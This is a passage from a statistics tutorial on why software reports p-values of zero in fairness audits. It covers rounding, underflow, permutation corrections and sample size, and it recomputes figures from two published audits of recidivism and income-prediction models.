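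When a program draws each shuffle independently, (b + 1)/(m + 1) is slightly too large, because a random shuffle may reproduce the real labelling. For two groups of five there are 252 labellings, and Phipson and Smyth calculate that a one-sided test with 100 shuffles and b = 0 has an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. With thousands of applicants, the difference is negligible.

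A program can also print 0 after checking every possible labelling if it doesn't count ties. Suppose the model tried on 16 applicants had selected all 8 from group A and none of the 8 from group B. Only the real labelling gives a gap that large in A's favour, so the one-sided p-value is 1/12,870, or about 0.00008. A program that counts only strictly larger gaps would print 0. Rounding errors can have the same effect, because two statistics that should be equal may differ in their last digit. SciPy avoids this by treating values that differ by less than about one part in 10¹⁴ as ties.

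SciPy also adds the 1s. By default it uses 9,999 shuffles and doubles the smaller one-sided p-value, so its smallest two-sided result is 0.0002. In the Python package permute, the correction is on by default, but a user who turns off the "plus1" setting can get a 0, according to statlab's *Source code for permute.core*. The bootstrap in equiboots can also return 0 when every resampled disparity has the same sign.

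The auditor can recognise this cause from the other p-values in the same output. If they are all multiples of 0.01 or 0.001, they are probably shares of 100 or 1,000 shuffles. The correction requires only m, the number of shuffles. Getting a p-value below 1/(m + 1) takes more shuffles, and *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a 2026 paper on protein structures, gives the number needed for a standard error of ε as about p(1 − p)/ε². A p-value near 0.05 needs about 1,900 shuffles for a standard error of 0.005, and one near 0.001 needs about 100,000 for a standard error of 0.0001.

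### An objection to the correction

Pesarin and Salmaso (2025), in *Permutation Tests for Complex Data*, include an algorithm for "estimating" the tail probability, and Marozzi, who follows Pesarin's approach, estimates it by b/m. Brainder's blog post *Biased, as it should be* summarises an objection to the added 1s from the 2010 edition of Pesarin and Salmaso's book. The objection is that if a disparity exists, the real statistic has a different distribution from the shuffled ones and should not be counted with them. If there is no disparity, all labellings are equally likely, so there is no reason to always include the real one while drawing the others at random. The corrected value is also biased. With a tail probability of 0.0001 and 1,000 shuffles, it averages 0.0011, eleven times the true value.

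Brainder replies that, without the correction, running fewer shuffles makes the most extreme result more likely. An auditor who ran a single shuffle on a model with no disparity would get a one-sided p-value of 0 half the time. The point about distributions is also weaker than it looks, because a significance level is only meant to limit errors when the null hypothesis is true, and in that case the real statistic comes from the same distribution as the shuffled ones. The auditor can legitimately report b/m as an estimate of the tail probability, with its upper bound of 3/m, but should use (b + 1)/(m + 1) when comparing against a significance level.

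### Rounding

A program that shows three decimals prints 0.000 for any p-value below 0.0005, and one that shows four prints 0.0000 for any below 0.00005. In a two-sided z-test, these limits correspond to z = 3.48 and z = 4.06, which are not unusual. In the COMPAS table, the gap in false omission rates between Black and white defendants has z = 3.69 and a p-value of 0.0002, which a three-decimal report would show as 0.000.

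A row of zeros after the decimal point, as in 0.000, suggests rounding, but Python's round function doesn't keep the extra zeros. It rounds 0.0002 to three decimals as 0.0. If a script rounds before it saves the results, the file contains a true 0 and the original digits are lost.

The auditor can then recompute the p-value from the test statistic. GraphPad's *How can I get exact P values below 0.0001 for t tests* describes the procedure for Prism, a statistics program that prints p-values to four decimals. The user sets Prism to show as many digits of t as possible, then enters t and the degrees of freedom in Excel's TDIST function. If a report gives no test statistic, the auditor can compute the p-value for a test of rates from the group counts.

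### Subtracting from 1

The upper-tail probability of a distribution is 1 minus the cumulative probability, and textbooks often calculate it that way. On a computer, the subtraction fails when the tail is very small. The usual number format, double precision, keeps about 16 significant digits, and the largest number it can hold below 1 is 1 − 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶. A cumulative probability within about 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.

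Maechler (2007), in *pnorm how to decide lower-tail true or false*, demonstrates this in the statistics language R. For z = 10, R's normal distribution function, pnorm, gives a cumulative probability of 1, so subtracting it from 1 gives 0. Using pnorm to compute the upper tail directly gives 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

For a normal test, subtracting the cumulative probability from 1 gives 0 from about z = 8.3. The COMPAS gap in false positive rates has z = 13.3 and a two-sided p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so a script that uses this subtraction would print 0. Just below z = 8.3, the result is nonzero but inaccurate, because it must be a whole multiple of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. At z = 8, the subtraction gives 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the correct tail probability is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Bolker (2002), in *pnorm, relative accuracy in the tails*, answered a user who had noticed this error as a jagged stretch between 8.0 and 8.3 in a curve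 that should have been smooth.

A p-value of zero probably comes from subtracting the cumulative probability from 1 if z is between about 8 and 37, or if other p-values in the output are 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ or small multiples of these. Calling the upper-tail function fixes this, using `lower.tail = FALSE` in R or `norm.sf` instead of `1 - norm.cdf` in SciPy.

The same subtraction explains why some functions in a library can return a tiny p-value while others return zero. A SciPy user asked why one test had returned 6.2 × 10⁻²⁶⁹ while other functions returned 0.0. In *Why do SciPy stats return very small but very high precision numbers?*, van Mulbregt (2019) explained that some functions calculate the small probability directly, while others subtract from 1 and can't return a non-zero result smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶.

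### Underflow

Calculating the upper tail directly lets software report much smaller p-values, but there is still a limit. The smallest positive number that double precision can hold at full accuracy is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Some programs continue to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ with fewer digits. Any result below a program's limit becomes 0, which is called underflow. R's source code for the normal distribution function sets the upper tail to 0 from z = 37.5193. Programs that use the smaller, less accurate numbers reach 0 at about z = 38.5.

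A z this large requires a large test set. The square of the pooled z can't exceed the number of people tested, so a test set of 1,407 people or fewer can't produce underflow in R, even if the model selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. With selection rates of 0.30 and 0.25, underflow takes about 225,000 people per group. If a pooled z-test on a few hundred people gives a p-value of 0, the cause must be something other than underflow.

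A p-value of zero can result from a standard error of zero. Suppose an auditor queries a language model at temperature zero with five templates, and the male version scores exactly one point higher each time. The differences have a standard deviation of 0, so their standard error is also 0, and a program that divides by it without checking gets an infinite t and a p-value of 0. The permutation test on the same five templates gives 0.06.

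When underflow causes the zero, the auditor can work with the logarithm of the p-value, which does not underflow. Suppose an error had copied every record of the hiring model 250 times. Then z would be 2.504 × √250 = 39.6, and R would return a p-value of 0. With the options `lower.tail = FALSE, log.p = TRUE`, R returns the natural logarithm of the upper-tail probability, −788.30. Adding ln 2 = 0.69 for the second tail and dividing by ln 10 = 2.303 gives −342.05, so the two-sided p-value is 10⁻³⁴²·⁰⁵, or 9 × 10⁻³⁴³. The corresponding SciPy function is `norm.logsf`.

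Another solution is to use a package that calculates with more digits. CKDGen, a research consortium in kidney genetics, warns users of one data set that some p-values are 0 because they are too small for the number format. In its example, an estimate of 0.2167 with a standard error of 0.0043 has a p-value of 5.158 × 10⁻⁵⁵⁴. The four digits in that p-value are not meaningful, because a standard error that rounds to 0.0043 can be anything from 0.00425 to 0.00435, which puts the p-value anywhere from about 10⁻⁵⁶⁶ to 10⁻⁵⁴¹.

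### R's "< 2.2e-16"

R often prints "p-value < 2.2e-16" instead of the p-value it calculated. R Core Team's *Format P Values* states that the formatting function replaces any p-value below a chosen limit with "<" and the limit. The default limit is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the distance from 1 to the next larger number in double precision. The result usually still contains the calculated p-value, which the user can see by printing that element on its own.

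The limit seems arbitrary for a program that can calculate tails down to 10⁻³⁰⁸. Dalgaard (2025), in *A very small p-value*, suspects that it is left over from when people subtracted from 1, and that it was meant to avoid printing 0 for a possible result. Bolker (2025), in *A very small p-value*, suggests instead that the limit is there because a smaller number is unlikely to describe accurately how improbable a result is in the real world.

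R packages differ in the smallest p-value they report, so one paper can contain several limits. *Pan-cancer analyses reveal cancer-type-specific fungal ecologies and bacteriome interactions*, a study of fungi in tumours, reports that one of its packages stopped at 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and another at 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. A result marked "p < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸" is therefore not necessarily stronger than one marked "p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶".

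### How much a tiny p-value can mean

A test on finite data can give a p-value of exactly 0 only if the null hypothesis makes the observed data impossible. For example, if a vendor claims that its model never rejects a qualified applicant, one such rejection disproves the claim. But a null hypothesis of equal selection rates doesn't rule out any particular sample. For the hiring model's test set, the number of possible labellings has 601 digits, so the smallest possible permutation p-value is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. This is positive, but double-precision arithmetic would round it to 0.

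The arithmetic behind such numbers is usually sound. In *exact values for p-values*, a thread on the R mailing list, David Duffy compared R's p-value for one test, 1.37 × 10⁻²⁹⁷, with a calculation that used many more digits, and the two agreed to about a dozen digits. The weak point is the assumed shape of the null distribution so far from its centre, where nobody can check it against data.

Suppose an audit with ten résumé templates gives an average difference 25 times its standard error. The normal distribution gives a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹³⁸. The t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard error based on ten values, gives 1 × 10⁻⁹. A permutation test that swaps the labels within each template can't go below 0.002. All three tests use the same ten differences and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, but the largest p-value is more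 than 10¹³⁴ times the smallest.

The normal approximation can also give a p-value that is far too large. *Uniform Approximation Is More Appropriate for Wilcoxon Rank-Sum Test* considers 20 genes that all rank above the other 9,980. The exact p-value is 2 × 10⁻⁶², while the normal approximation gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. An auditor would see the same discrepancy if all 20 members of a small group had larger prediction errors than everyone else in a test set of 10,000.

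Dependence between records has a similarly large effect. When z is large, the exponent of the p-value is roughly proportional to z², which is proportional to the number of independent records. If correlation halves that number, a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹³⁸ becomes 6 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

Ordinary mistakes are also far more probable than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even a one-in-a-million chance that someone swapped two columns or joined the wrong files is 10⁹⁴ times as large. Van Mulbregt told the SciPy user that a very small probability may also be a sign that the test's assumptions do not hold. An auditor should check for duplicates, repeated people and a standard error near zero before interpreting such a small p-value.

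A valid p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, like any other, doesn't measure the size of a disparity, identify its cause or give the probability that the model is fair. With ten million people in each group, selection rates of 0.30 and 0.29 give z = 49, and the software prints a p-value of 0 even though the rates differ by only one percentage point.

### What to write in a report

"p = 0" is always wrong for a test of equal rates, and readers may take "p = 0.000" to mean the same thing. What to report instead depends on why the software printed zero.

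| What the software did | What the auditor should write |
|---|---|
| No shuffle out of 1,000 reached the observed gap | "p = 0.001 (permutation test; none of 1,000 shuffles was as extreme)" |
| Rounded to 0.000 | "p = 0.0002" after recomputing it, or "p < 0.001" |
| Subtracted from 1 | "z = 13.3, p < 0.001", after checking the upper tail |
| Underflowed | "z = 49, p < 0.001; the software returned 0 because of underflow" |
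| Divided by a standard error of zero | No p-value from that test; use a permutation test |
| Printed "< 2.2e-16" | "p < 0.001", or "p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ (R's display limit)" |
| Printed 0 in someone else's audit, with no way to recompute it | "The audit reports p = 0 and does not give enough detail to recover the value" |

For most audits, "p < 0.001" is enough, since no sensible decision depends on whether the value is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰. A correction for many tests may require smaller p-values, but rarely below 10⁻¹⁶, because, as Dalgaard remarks, even whole-genome scans do not involve trillions of tests. The auditor should still save the unrounded test statistic, or the logarithm of the p-value, so that others can apply a correction later.

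Readers can also use the test statistic to spot mistakes. In the mailing-list thread with Bolker's message, Michael Dewey mentions a 2015 paper in *Nature* that reports Z = 405 and P = 2.2 × 10⁻²²⁶. If Z is a standard normal statistic, these numbers are inconsistent, because the p-value for 405 would be about 10⁻³⁵⁶²⁰.

The p-value should come after the rates, the disparity and its confidence interval. For the COMPAS false positive rates, a full statement would be: "The false positive rate was 0.448 for 1,795 Black defendants and 0.235 for 1,488 white defendants, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.182 to 0.245; unpooled z-test, z = 13.3, p < 0.001)."

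## Two published audits with zero p-values, recomputed

A reader can often check a reported p-value of 0 without the data or the code. The two-proportion test needs only a rate and a count for each group, and most audits publish both, though not always in the same table. If the paper's test statistic is much larger than the z computed from these figures, the square of their ratio is the factor by which the number of independent records would have to grow to produce the paper's result. A statistic three times too large, for example, would require nine times as many records. The two audits below, one of recidivism predictions and one of income predictions, both report p-values of 0 that their rates and counts do not fully support.

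### A recidivism audit with 250 folds

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models to predict which people on parole would reoffend, then tested the models for racial bias under 14 definitions of fairness. The data come from a forecasting competition run by the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice. They cover only Black and white people because there were so few people of other races that including them might have revealed their identities.

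Joshi divided the records into 250 folds and tested each fold with models trained on the rest. For most definitions, Joshi computed a rate for each group in every fold and compared the 250 white rates with the 250 Black rates in a two-sample t-test. Most of the p-values appear as 0.

The number of records needs checking first. Joshi gives it as 250,000, but Mohler (2024), in *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*, counts 25,835 people released from prison to parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. The government's catalogue entry, Office of Justice Programs' *NIJ's Recidivism Challenge Full Dataset* (2021), lists roughly 26,000 training and test records together. Joshi's own results match the smaller number. The cells in one set of tables, which sorts everyone by predicted outcome, add up to 10,949 white and 14,801 Black people, a total of 25,750. That is exactly 250 folds of 103 people, which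 would leave 85 of the 25,835 unused.

### The accuracy gaps

With these counts, a reader can test the gaps in accuracy, meaning the share of people whose outcome the model predicted correctly. For logistic regression, the overall accuracy is 0.656 and the gap between white and Black people is 0.009. The pooled standard error is

√(0.656 × 0.344 × (1/10,949 + 1/14,801)) = 0.0060

so z = 0.009/0.0060 = 1.50. Joshi reports a t of 15.09. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to all four models and are not in Joshi's paper.

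| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Joshi's t | Joshi's p-value | Two-proportion z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.009 | 15.09 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.715 | 0.016 | 29.92 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.005 |
| Random forest | 0.722 | 0.015 | 28.86 | 0 | 2.66 | 0.008 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.737 | 0.007 | 14.24 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.21 |

Two of the four findings are no longer significant at the 0.05 level. Rounding in the published gaps doesn't change this, because any gap that rounds to 0.009 or 0.007 gives a z below 1.6. The z-test also doesn't account for the training data that the folds share, so the true p-values may be somewhat larger.

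Joshi's t values are 10 to 11.3 times the z values. The audit would have needed 2.6 to 3.3 million independent people to produce those t values with gaps of this size. Even the 250,000 records that Joshi mentions would give z values of only 4.7, 8.8, 8.3 and 3.9.

### Where the factor of ten might come from

Testing by fold does not by itself explain the difference. An average fold contains 44 white and 59 Black people. In groups that small, chance alone makes the accuracy of logistic regression vary from fold to fold, with a standard deviation of about 0.072 for white people and 0.062 for Black people. A t-test on 250 such folds has a standard error of

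√((0.072² + 0.062²)/250) = 0.0060

which is the same as in the z-test. Joshi's t of 15.09 implies a standard error of 0.0006. The fold results would have to vary ten times less than chance allows in groups of this size.

The Nadeau–Bengio correction for shared training data makes little difference either. Each test fold is 1/249 the size of its training set, so the correction divides t by about 1.4, which leaves t at 10.7 for logistic regression.

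Overlapping test sets are one possible explanation. Suppose that, instead of using separate folds, the code drew a random share f of the records as a test set, trained on the rest, and repeated this 250 times. The same people would then appear in many test sets. If the model's prediction for each person hardly changed between runs, the rates would vary only because of who happened to be in each test set, and a t-test that treated the 250 results as independent would exceed the correct z by a factor of

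√(250 × f/(1 − f))

With 30% of the records held out, a common choice, the factor is 10.4. The four t values would be about 15.6, 29.1, 27.5 and 13.1, close to Joshi's 15.1, 29.9, 28.9 and 14.2.

The match suggests that this happened but does not prove it. Joshi describes ordinary cross-validation, in which each person is in exactly one test set, and the total of 250 × 103 fits that description. A programming error elsewhere could also have made the standard errors too small. Joshi does not discuss the discrepancy, so finding the cause would require checking the code.

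### The selection rates

The same tables allow a direct check of what Joshi calls group fairness, which compares how often each model predicts that a person will not reoffend, the prediction Joshi treats as positive. The tables compare each person's original prediction with a second prediction. The original predictions are in the columns, so the reader has to add down each column to get their totals.

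| Model | White, predicted not to reoffend | Black, predicted not to reoffend | Gap from counts | Joshi's gap | Joshi's t | z from counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,044 (0.278) | 3,982 (0.269) | 0.009 | 0.023 | 31.76 | 1.60 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 4,257 (0.389) | 5,027 (0.340) | 0.049 | 0.049 | 87.41 | 8.12 |
| Random forest | 4,075 (0.372) | 4,583 (0.310) | 0.063 | 0.064 | 112.19 | 10.5 |
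| Gradient boosting | 4,453 (0.407) | 5,326 (0.360) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 83.90 | 7.66 |

For the last three models, the gaps agree with Joshi's and the t values are again about 11 times too large. The error does not change the conclusion here, because a z of 7.66 is very strong evidence against equal selection rates, but zero is still a poor way to report the three p-values.

For logistic regression, however, Joshi reports a gap of 0.023, more than twice the gap calculated from the counts. Averaging over equal-sized folds should not create a difference that large. The gap from the counts has a one-sided p-value of 0.055, just above the 0.05 level, whereas a gap of 0.023 would give a z of 4.1. The reported gap and the counts can't both be right, and a reader can't tell which is wrong.

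### When a count is missing

Some of Joshi's tests need counts that the paper doesn't include. One of these tests concerns people who did not reoffend but were predicted to. The National Institute of Justice used this error to judge fairness in the competition, because wrongly labelling someone high-risk can lead to excessive supervision. The agency calls the error a false positive, but Joshi calls it a false negative because the positive prediction in Joshi's paper is that a person will not reoffend.

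All four models made this error more often for Black people, by 0.042, 0.071, 0.088 and 0.054. To test these gaps, a reader needs the number of people in each group who did not reoffend. Joshi does not report it, but other results in the paper set a minimum for it.

Gradient boosting predicted that 4,453 white people would not reoffend. Its accuracy implies about 2,840 wrong predictions of any kind for white people. Even if all of these were among the 4,453, about 1,600 white people really did not reoffend. The same reasoning gives at least 1,390 Black people. The variance of a proportion is greatest when the proportion is 0.5, so the standard error of the gap can't exceed

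0.5 × √(1/1,600 + 1/1,390) = 0.018

The smallest of the four gaps, 0.042, therefore has a z of at least 2.3, and the largest has a z of at least 4.8. Joshi's conclusion that all four models are worse for Black people in this respect holds even under the least favourable assumptions about the missing counts. It is arguably the audit's most important conclusion, given what the error can mean for someone on parole.

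### How small Joshi's zeros are

Joshi's zeros stand for very different p-values. The next table takes each test statistic at face value and recomputes the p-value from it.

| Test | Test statistic | Printed p-value | Recomputed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between scores and outcomes, random forest | chi-square 54.27, 19 degrees of freedom | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Calibration compared between groups, logistic regression | chi-square 47.70, 9 degrees of freedom | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
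| Negative predictive value, gradient boosting | t = 12.94, 498 degrees of freedom | 0 | 2 × 10⁻³³ |
| Change of prediction when race is switched, linear discriminant analysis, white people | 265 changes one way, none the other | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| Average score among people who reoffended, gradient boosting | t = −732.08, 498 degrees of freedom | 0 | about 10⁻⁷⁵⁷ |

The largest of these, 0.00003, rounds to zero at four decimals. Joshi prints another p-value as 0.0005, which suggests that the paper rounds to that precision. Seven of the t values are above 96 in absolute value, and with 498 degrees of freedom, a t that large makes the p-value underflow.

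The recomputed p-values are correct only if the published statistics are. If the t of 12.94 is too large by the same factor as the accuracy results, the correct statistic is about 1.2. The printed 0 would then stand for a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant, rather than 10⁻³³.

The value of 10⁻⁷⁵⁷ is suspect for another reason. It comes from a gap of 0.321 between the average scores of white and Black people who reoffended, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the share of these people whom the model wrongly predicted would not reoffend differs by only 0.022 between the groups. Both figures can be right only if the two groups' scores lie far apart and mostly on the same side of the cutoff. An auditor should look at the individual scores before reporting either figure.

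The chi-square tests have a different weakness. Joshi divides the scores into ten bands and counts the white people in each who did not reoffend. The test compares this count with the number expected if white people had the same rate as Black people in that band, then divides the squared difference by the white count. This treats the white count as known, although it also varies by chance. If the groups are equally well calibrated, each band should add about 1 to the statistic. With Joshi's group sizes, a band would add about 1.6 if 10% of its members did not reoffend, 0.9 if half did not, and 0.2 if 90% did not. These errors partly offset, so the total may be too high or too low. Summing the squared z values for the bands would avoid the problem.

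The p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰ is calculated correctly, but the test's outcome was nearly certain in advance. Joshi switched each person's recorded race and ran the model again. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so switching race shifts every white person's score in the same direction. Any predictions that change must therefore change in the same direction, unless the sign of the weight for race differs between folds. The 265 changes show that race has some weight in the model. The useful result is that 265 of 10,949 white people, or 2.4%, would have received the other prediction.

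### One-sided tests with a p-value of 1

Joshi also reports several p-values of 1. Most of the tests are one-sided and can detect only unfairness to Black people. If the observed gap is large in the opposite direction, nearly all the null distribution is more extreme in the tested direction, and the p-value is close to 1.

For positive predictive value, all four models have a p-value of 1. When the models predicted that someone would not reoffend, they were correct more often for white people. Joshi concludes that there is no violation against Black people but a statistically significant one against white people. The one-sided test does not support the second conclusion, because also counting p-values above 0.95 as significant doubles the test's error rate.

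Joshi is also inconsistent about this. Logistic regression has a p-value of 1 in the tests of negative predictive value and of the balance between the two kinds of error. In both cases, Joshi reports only that the model does not violate the criterion.

The gaps in positive predictive value, which are 0.050, 0.028, 0.012 and 0.012, also need to be compared with their standard errors. The selection-rate table gives the number of people each rate is based on. If about 70% of these predictions were correct, roughly the models' overall accuracy, the z values are 4.5, 2.9, 1.2 and 1.3. On that assumption, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would find a disparity for logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis but not for the other two models.

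The weakest claim concerns people who reoffended after logistic regression had predicted they would not. The gap is 0.001, with t = −2.03 and a one-sided p-value of 0.979. Joshi calls this significant "reverse discrimination". A two-sided test with that t would have a p-value of 0.043. But for any error rate between 5% and 95%, the standard error would be at least 0.0027 even if all 25,750 people had reoffended. Allowing for rounding, z is below 0.6, so the data provide no evidence of a difference in either direction.

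### LinkedIn's toolkit and the Adult data

The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT) (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) is a software library for measuring fairness in very large data sets. It includes the permutation test of DiCiccio and colleagues. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi tried the toolkit on the Adult data, a standard collection of 1994 US census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared women and men and reported a p-value of 0.0 for both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

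The true positive rates are 0.511 for one sex and 0.593 for the other. The standard error depends on how many women and men among the test set's roughly 7,400 records earned more than $50,000. The official source of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), gives a total of 48,842 records but no breakdown by sex and income. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and 45,222 records after removing those with missing values. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) has the full breakdown in a table by race, sex and income, whose cells add up to the same 45,222.

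| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000, complete records | 1,669 | 9,539 |
| $50,000 or less, complete records | 13,026 | 20,988 |
| Above $50,000, expected among 7,400 | 273 | 1,561 |
| $50,000 or less, expected among 7,400 | 2,132 | 3,434 |

The last two rows assume the test set was a random sample of the complete records. Including incomplete records would change little, since women make up 32.5% of the complete records and 33.2% of all records.

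If women have the lower rate, the standard error of the difference in true positive rates is

√(0.511 × 0.489/273 + 0.593 × 0.407/1,561) = 0.033

and z = 0.082/0.033 = 2.5, for a p-value of 0.012. Swapping the two rates also gives a z of 2.5. The small number of high-earning women accounts for most of the standard error.

The false positive rates are calculated from many more people, and their difference has a z of about 12. The p-value is below 10⁻³⁰, so in a permutation test with any practical number of shuffles, no shuffle would give a difference as extreme, and the test could print 0.0. A p-value of 0.012 should not normally be printed as 0.0, because with 1,000 shuffles the probability that none is as extreme as the real data is about five in a million.

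### What could have produced the second zero

The most obvious possible explanation is duplicated data. To compare computing speeds, Vasudevan and Kenthapadi copied the test set until it held as many as 10 million records. At that size, each person appears about 1,350 times, which would multiply z by √1,350 ≈ 37, from 2.5 to about 92. Any permutation test that shuffled those rows separately would print a p-value of 0. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi do not say whether they ran the significance test on the original records or the copies.

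According to the toolkit's documentation, LiFT runs its permutation test on a sample of rows when the file is large, and the user sets the approximate sample size. A sample of 7,400 rows from the 10 million would contain few repeats of the same person and would usually give a z near 2.5. A sample of 50,000 rows would give a z of about 6.5 and a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Copying therefore explains the zero only if the sample was several times larger than the original test set.

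Using fewer shuffles also makes a reported zero more likely. With only 100, a test with a true p-value of 0.012 would find no shuffle as extreme as the real data about 30% of the time. Shuffling without studentising would make a zero more likely too. Women are 32% of the people in the data but only 15% of the high earners, so the null distribution would be only 0.76 times as wide as it should be. The p-value would fall to about 0.001, and 1,000 shuffles would produce a zero in more than a third of runs. The method of DiCiccio and colleagues avoids this error when the software applies it in full.

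The rates may be averages of predicted probabilities, because LiFT uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions if the user sets no cutoff. The true positive rate is then the average predicted probability among people who earn more than $50,000. Probabilities usually vary less than decisions, which can only be 0 or 1, so the formula for proportions gives too large a standard error. If the probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, for example, z would be 4.2 and the p-value 0.00003. A test with 1,000 shuffles would then print 0 in 97% of runs, even with no copied records.

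Rerunning the test on the original 7,400 records with a fixed cutoff and 10,000 shuffles could settle the matter. Until someone does that, the published rates support a weaker claim than a p-value of 0.0. If these rates are shares of people, the true positive rates differ by 0.082, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.146 and a p-value of about 0.01.

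## Sample size, power and the size of the disparity

With the hiring model's selection rates fixed at 0.30 and 0.25, the same z-test can give a p-value of 0.43 or one so small that it underflows to 0, depending only on the number of people.

| People per group | z | p-value | 95% interval for the disparity | Smallest gap that is significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.43 | −0.074 to 0.174 | 0.124 |
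| 1,000 | 2.50 | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.089 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 7.92 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.038 to 0.062 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 25.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁸ | 0.046 to 0.054 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.2 | about 10⁻¹³⁶³, printed as 0 | 0.049 to 0.051 | 0.001 |

With 100 people in each group, the auditor can't reject equal selection rates, but this is little evidence in the model's favour. If the population disparity were 0.05, the test would have a power of only 12%, so 88 audits in 100 would miss it. The audits that found a significant gap would overestimate it, because the test rejects only when the observed gap is above 0.124, more than twice the true one. About one in 40 of these audits would also show the gap in the wrong direction.

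With a million people in each group, a gap of little more than a tenth of a percentage point is statistically significant. Few real groups have selection rates that close, so an auditor with this much data will reject the null hypothesis for almost any model, including models whose disparity is too small to matter in practice.

### How many people an audit needs

The auditor can avoid the first problem by calculating the sample size in advance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that covers most of the usual rates. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

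n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / (D − δ)²

Here α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. D is the population disparity that the audit should be able to detect, and δ is the tolerance, which is zero in a test of exact equality. For selection rates, σ_A² is p_A(1 − p_A), and σ_B² is defined the same way. At a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The test of exact equality rejects when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the test to reject in 80% of test sets.

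For selection rates of 0.30 and 0.25, the formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

people per group. For rates of 0.28 and 0.27, it gives about 31,000. The gap is five times smaller, so the audit needs 25 times as many people.

Singh and colleagues use 1.96 in the formula, but their test is one-sided, so 1.645 would be enough. That would reduce 1,250 to about 980, so their version gives a larger sample than necessary. The auditor can take rough values of the rates from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. D should be the smallest disparity that would matter, not the one the auditor expects to find. It is pointless to calculate the "power" of a finished audit from the observed gap, because the answer depends only on the p-value. A result with p = 0.05, for example, always has a power of about 50% by this calculation.

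An audit needs more people in total when the groups it samples are unequal in size. If group B makes up 10% of the applicants and the auditor samples them at random, the audit needs about 6,620 people, 662 of them from B, instead of the 2,500 it needs with equal groups. Adding more people from A soon stops helping, because the test would need about 590 people from B even if the auditor knew A's selection rate exactly. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient design samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation (σ), which for the hiring model means an almost even split.

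Comparing error rates usually takes more people than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only part of the group. For a true positive rate, σ² is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the share of the group that is actually positive. With the hiring data's qualified shares of 40% and 30%, detecting a difference between true positive rates of 0.60 and 0.55 would take about 4,500 applicants per group, 3.6 times as many as for selection rates. Singh and colleagues found a ratio of 1.6 for a model that predicts income. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.15 would take about 1,040 applicants per group, fewer than for selection rates, because most applicants are unqualified and rates near zero vary less.

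In practice, the number of positive cases in the smaller group limits the test's power. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited models for 16 simulated diseases across 15 patient attributes, such as insurance and housing, in *KAISEN*. They counted the diseases in which each attribute showed a significant disparity. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the disparity, but 0.78 with that size divided by the smallest disparity the data could reliably detect. An attribute may therefore show no significant disparities because the data included too few patients.

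Many audits of small groups lack adequate statistical power. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, compared how well two kinds of model ranked patients within each subgroup. Only 57 of 156 subgroups (36.5%) had enough patients for adequate power, and the largest observed difference was in a subgroup with a very uncertain estimate.

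### Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing

Ferrara and colleagues designed Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing for audits that divide people by several attributes at once and end up with groups of very different sizes. The method compares each group's selection rate with the rate among everyone else. It first counts the selected and unselected people inside the group and outside it. If each of these four counts is at least 30, it uses the unpooled z-test, also known as a Wald test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation.

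The switch avoids the zero variance that the unpooled formula produces when a model selects nobody in a group. One group in the census data consisted of two girls under 18 in the "Other" race category, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The formula gave a 95% interval of −0.204 to −0.192 for the disparity. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because every resample of two identical outcomes is the same.

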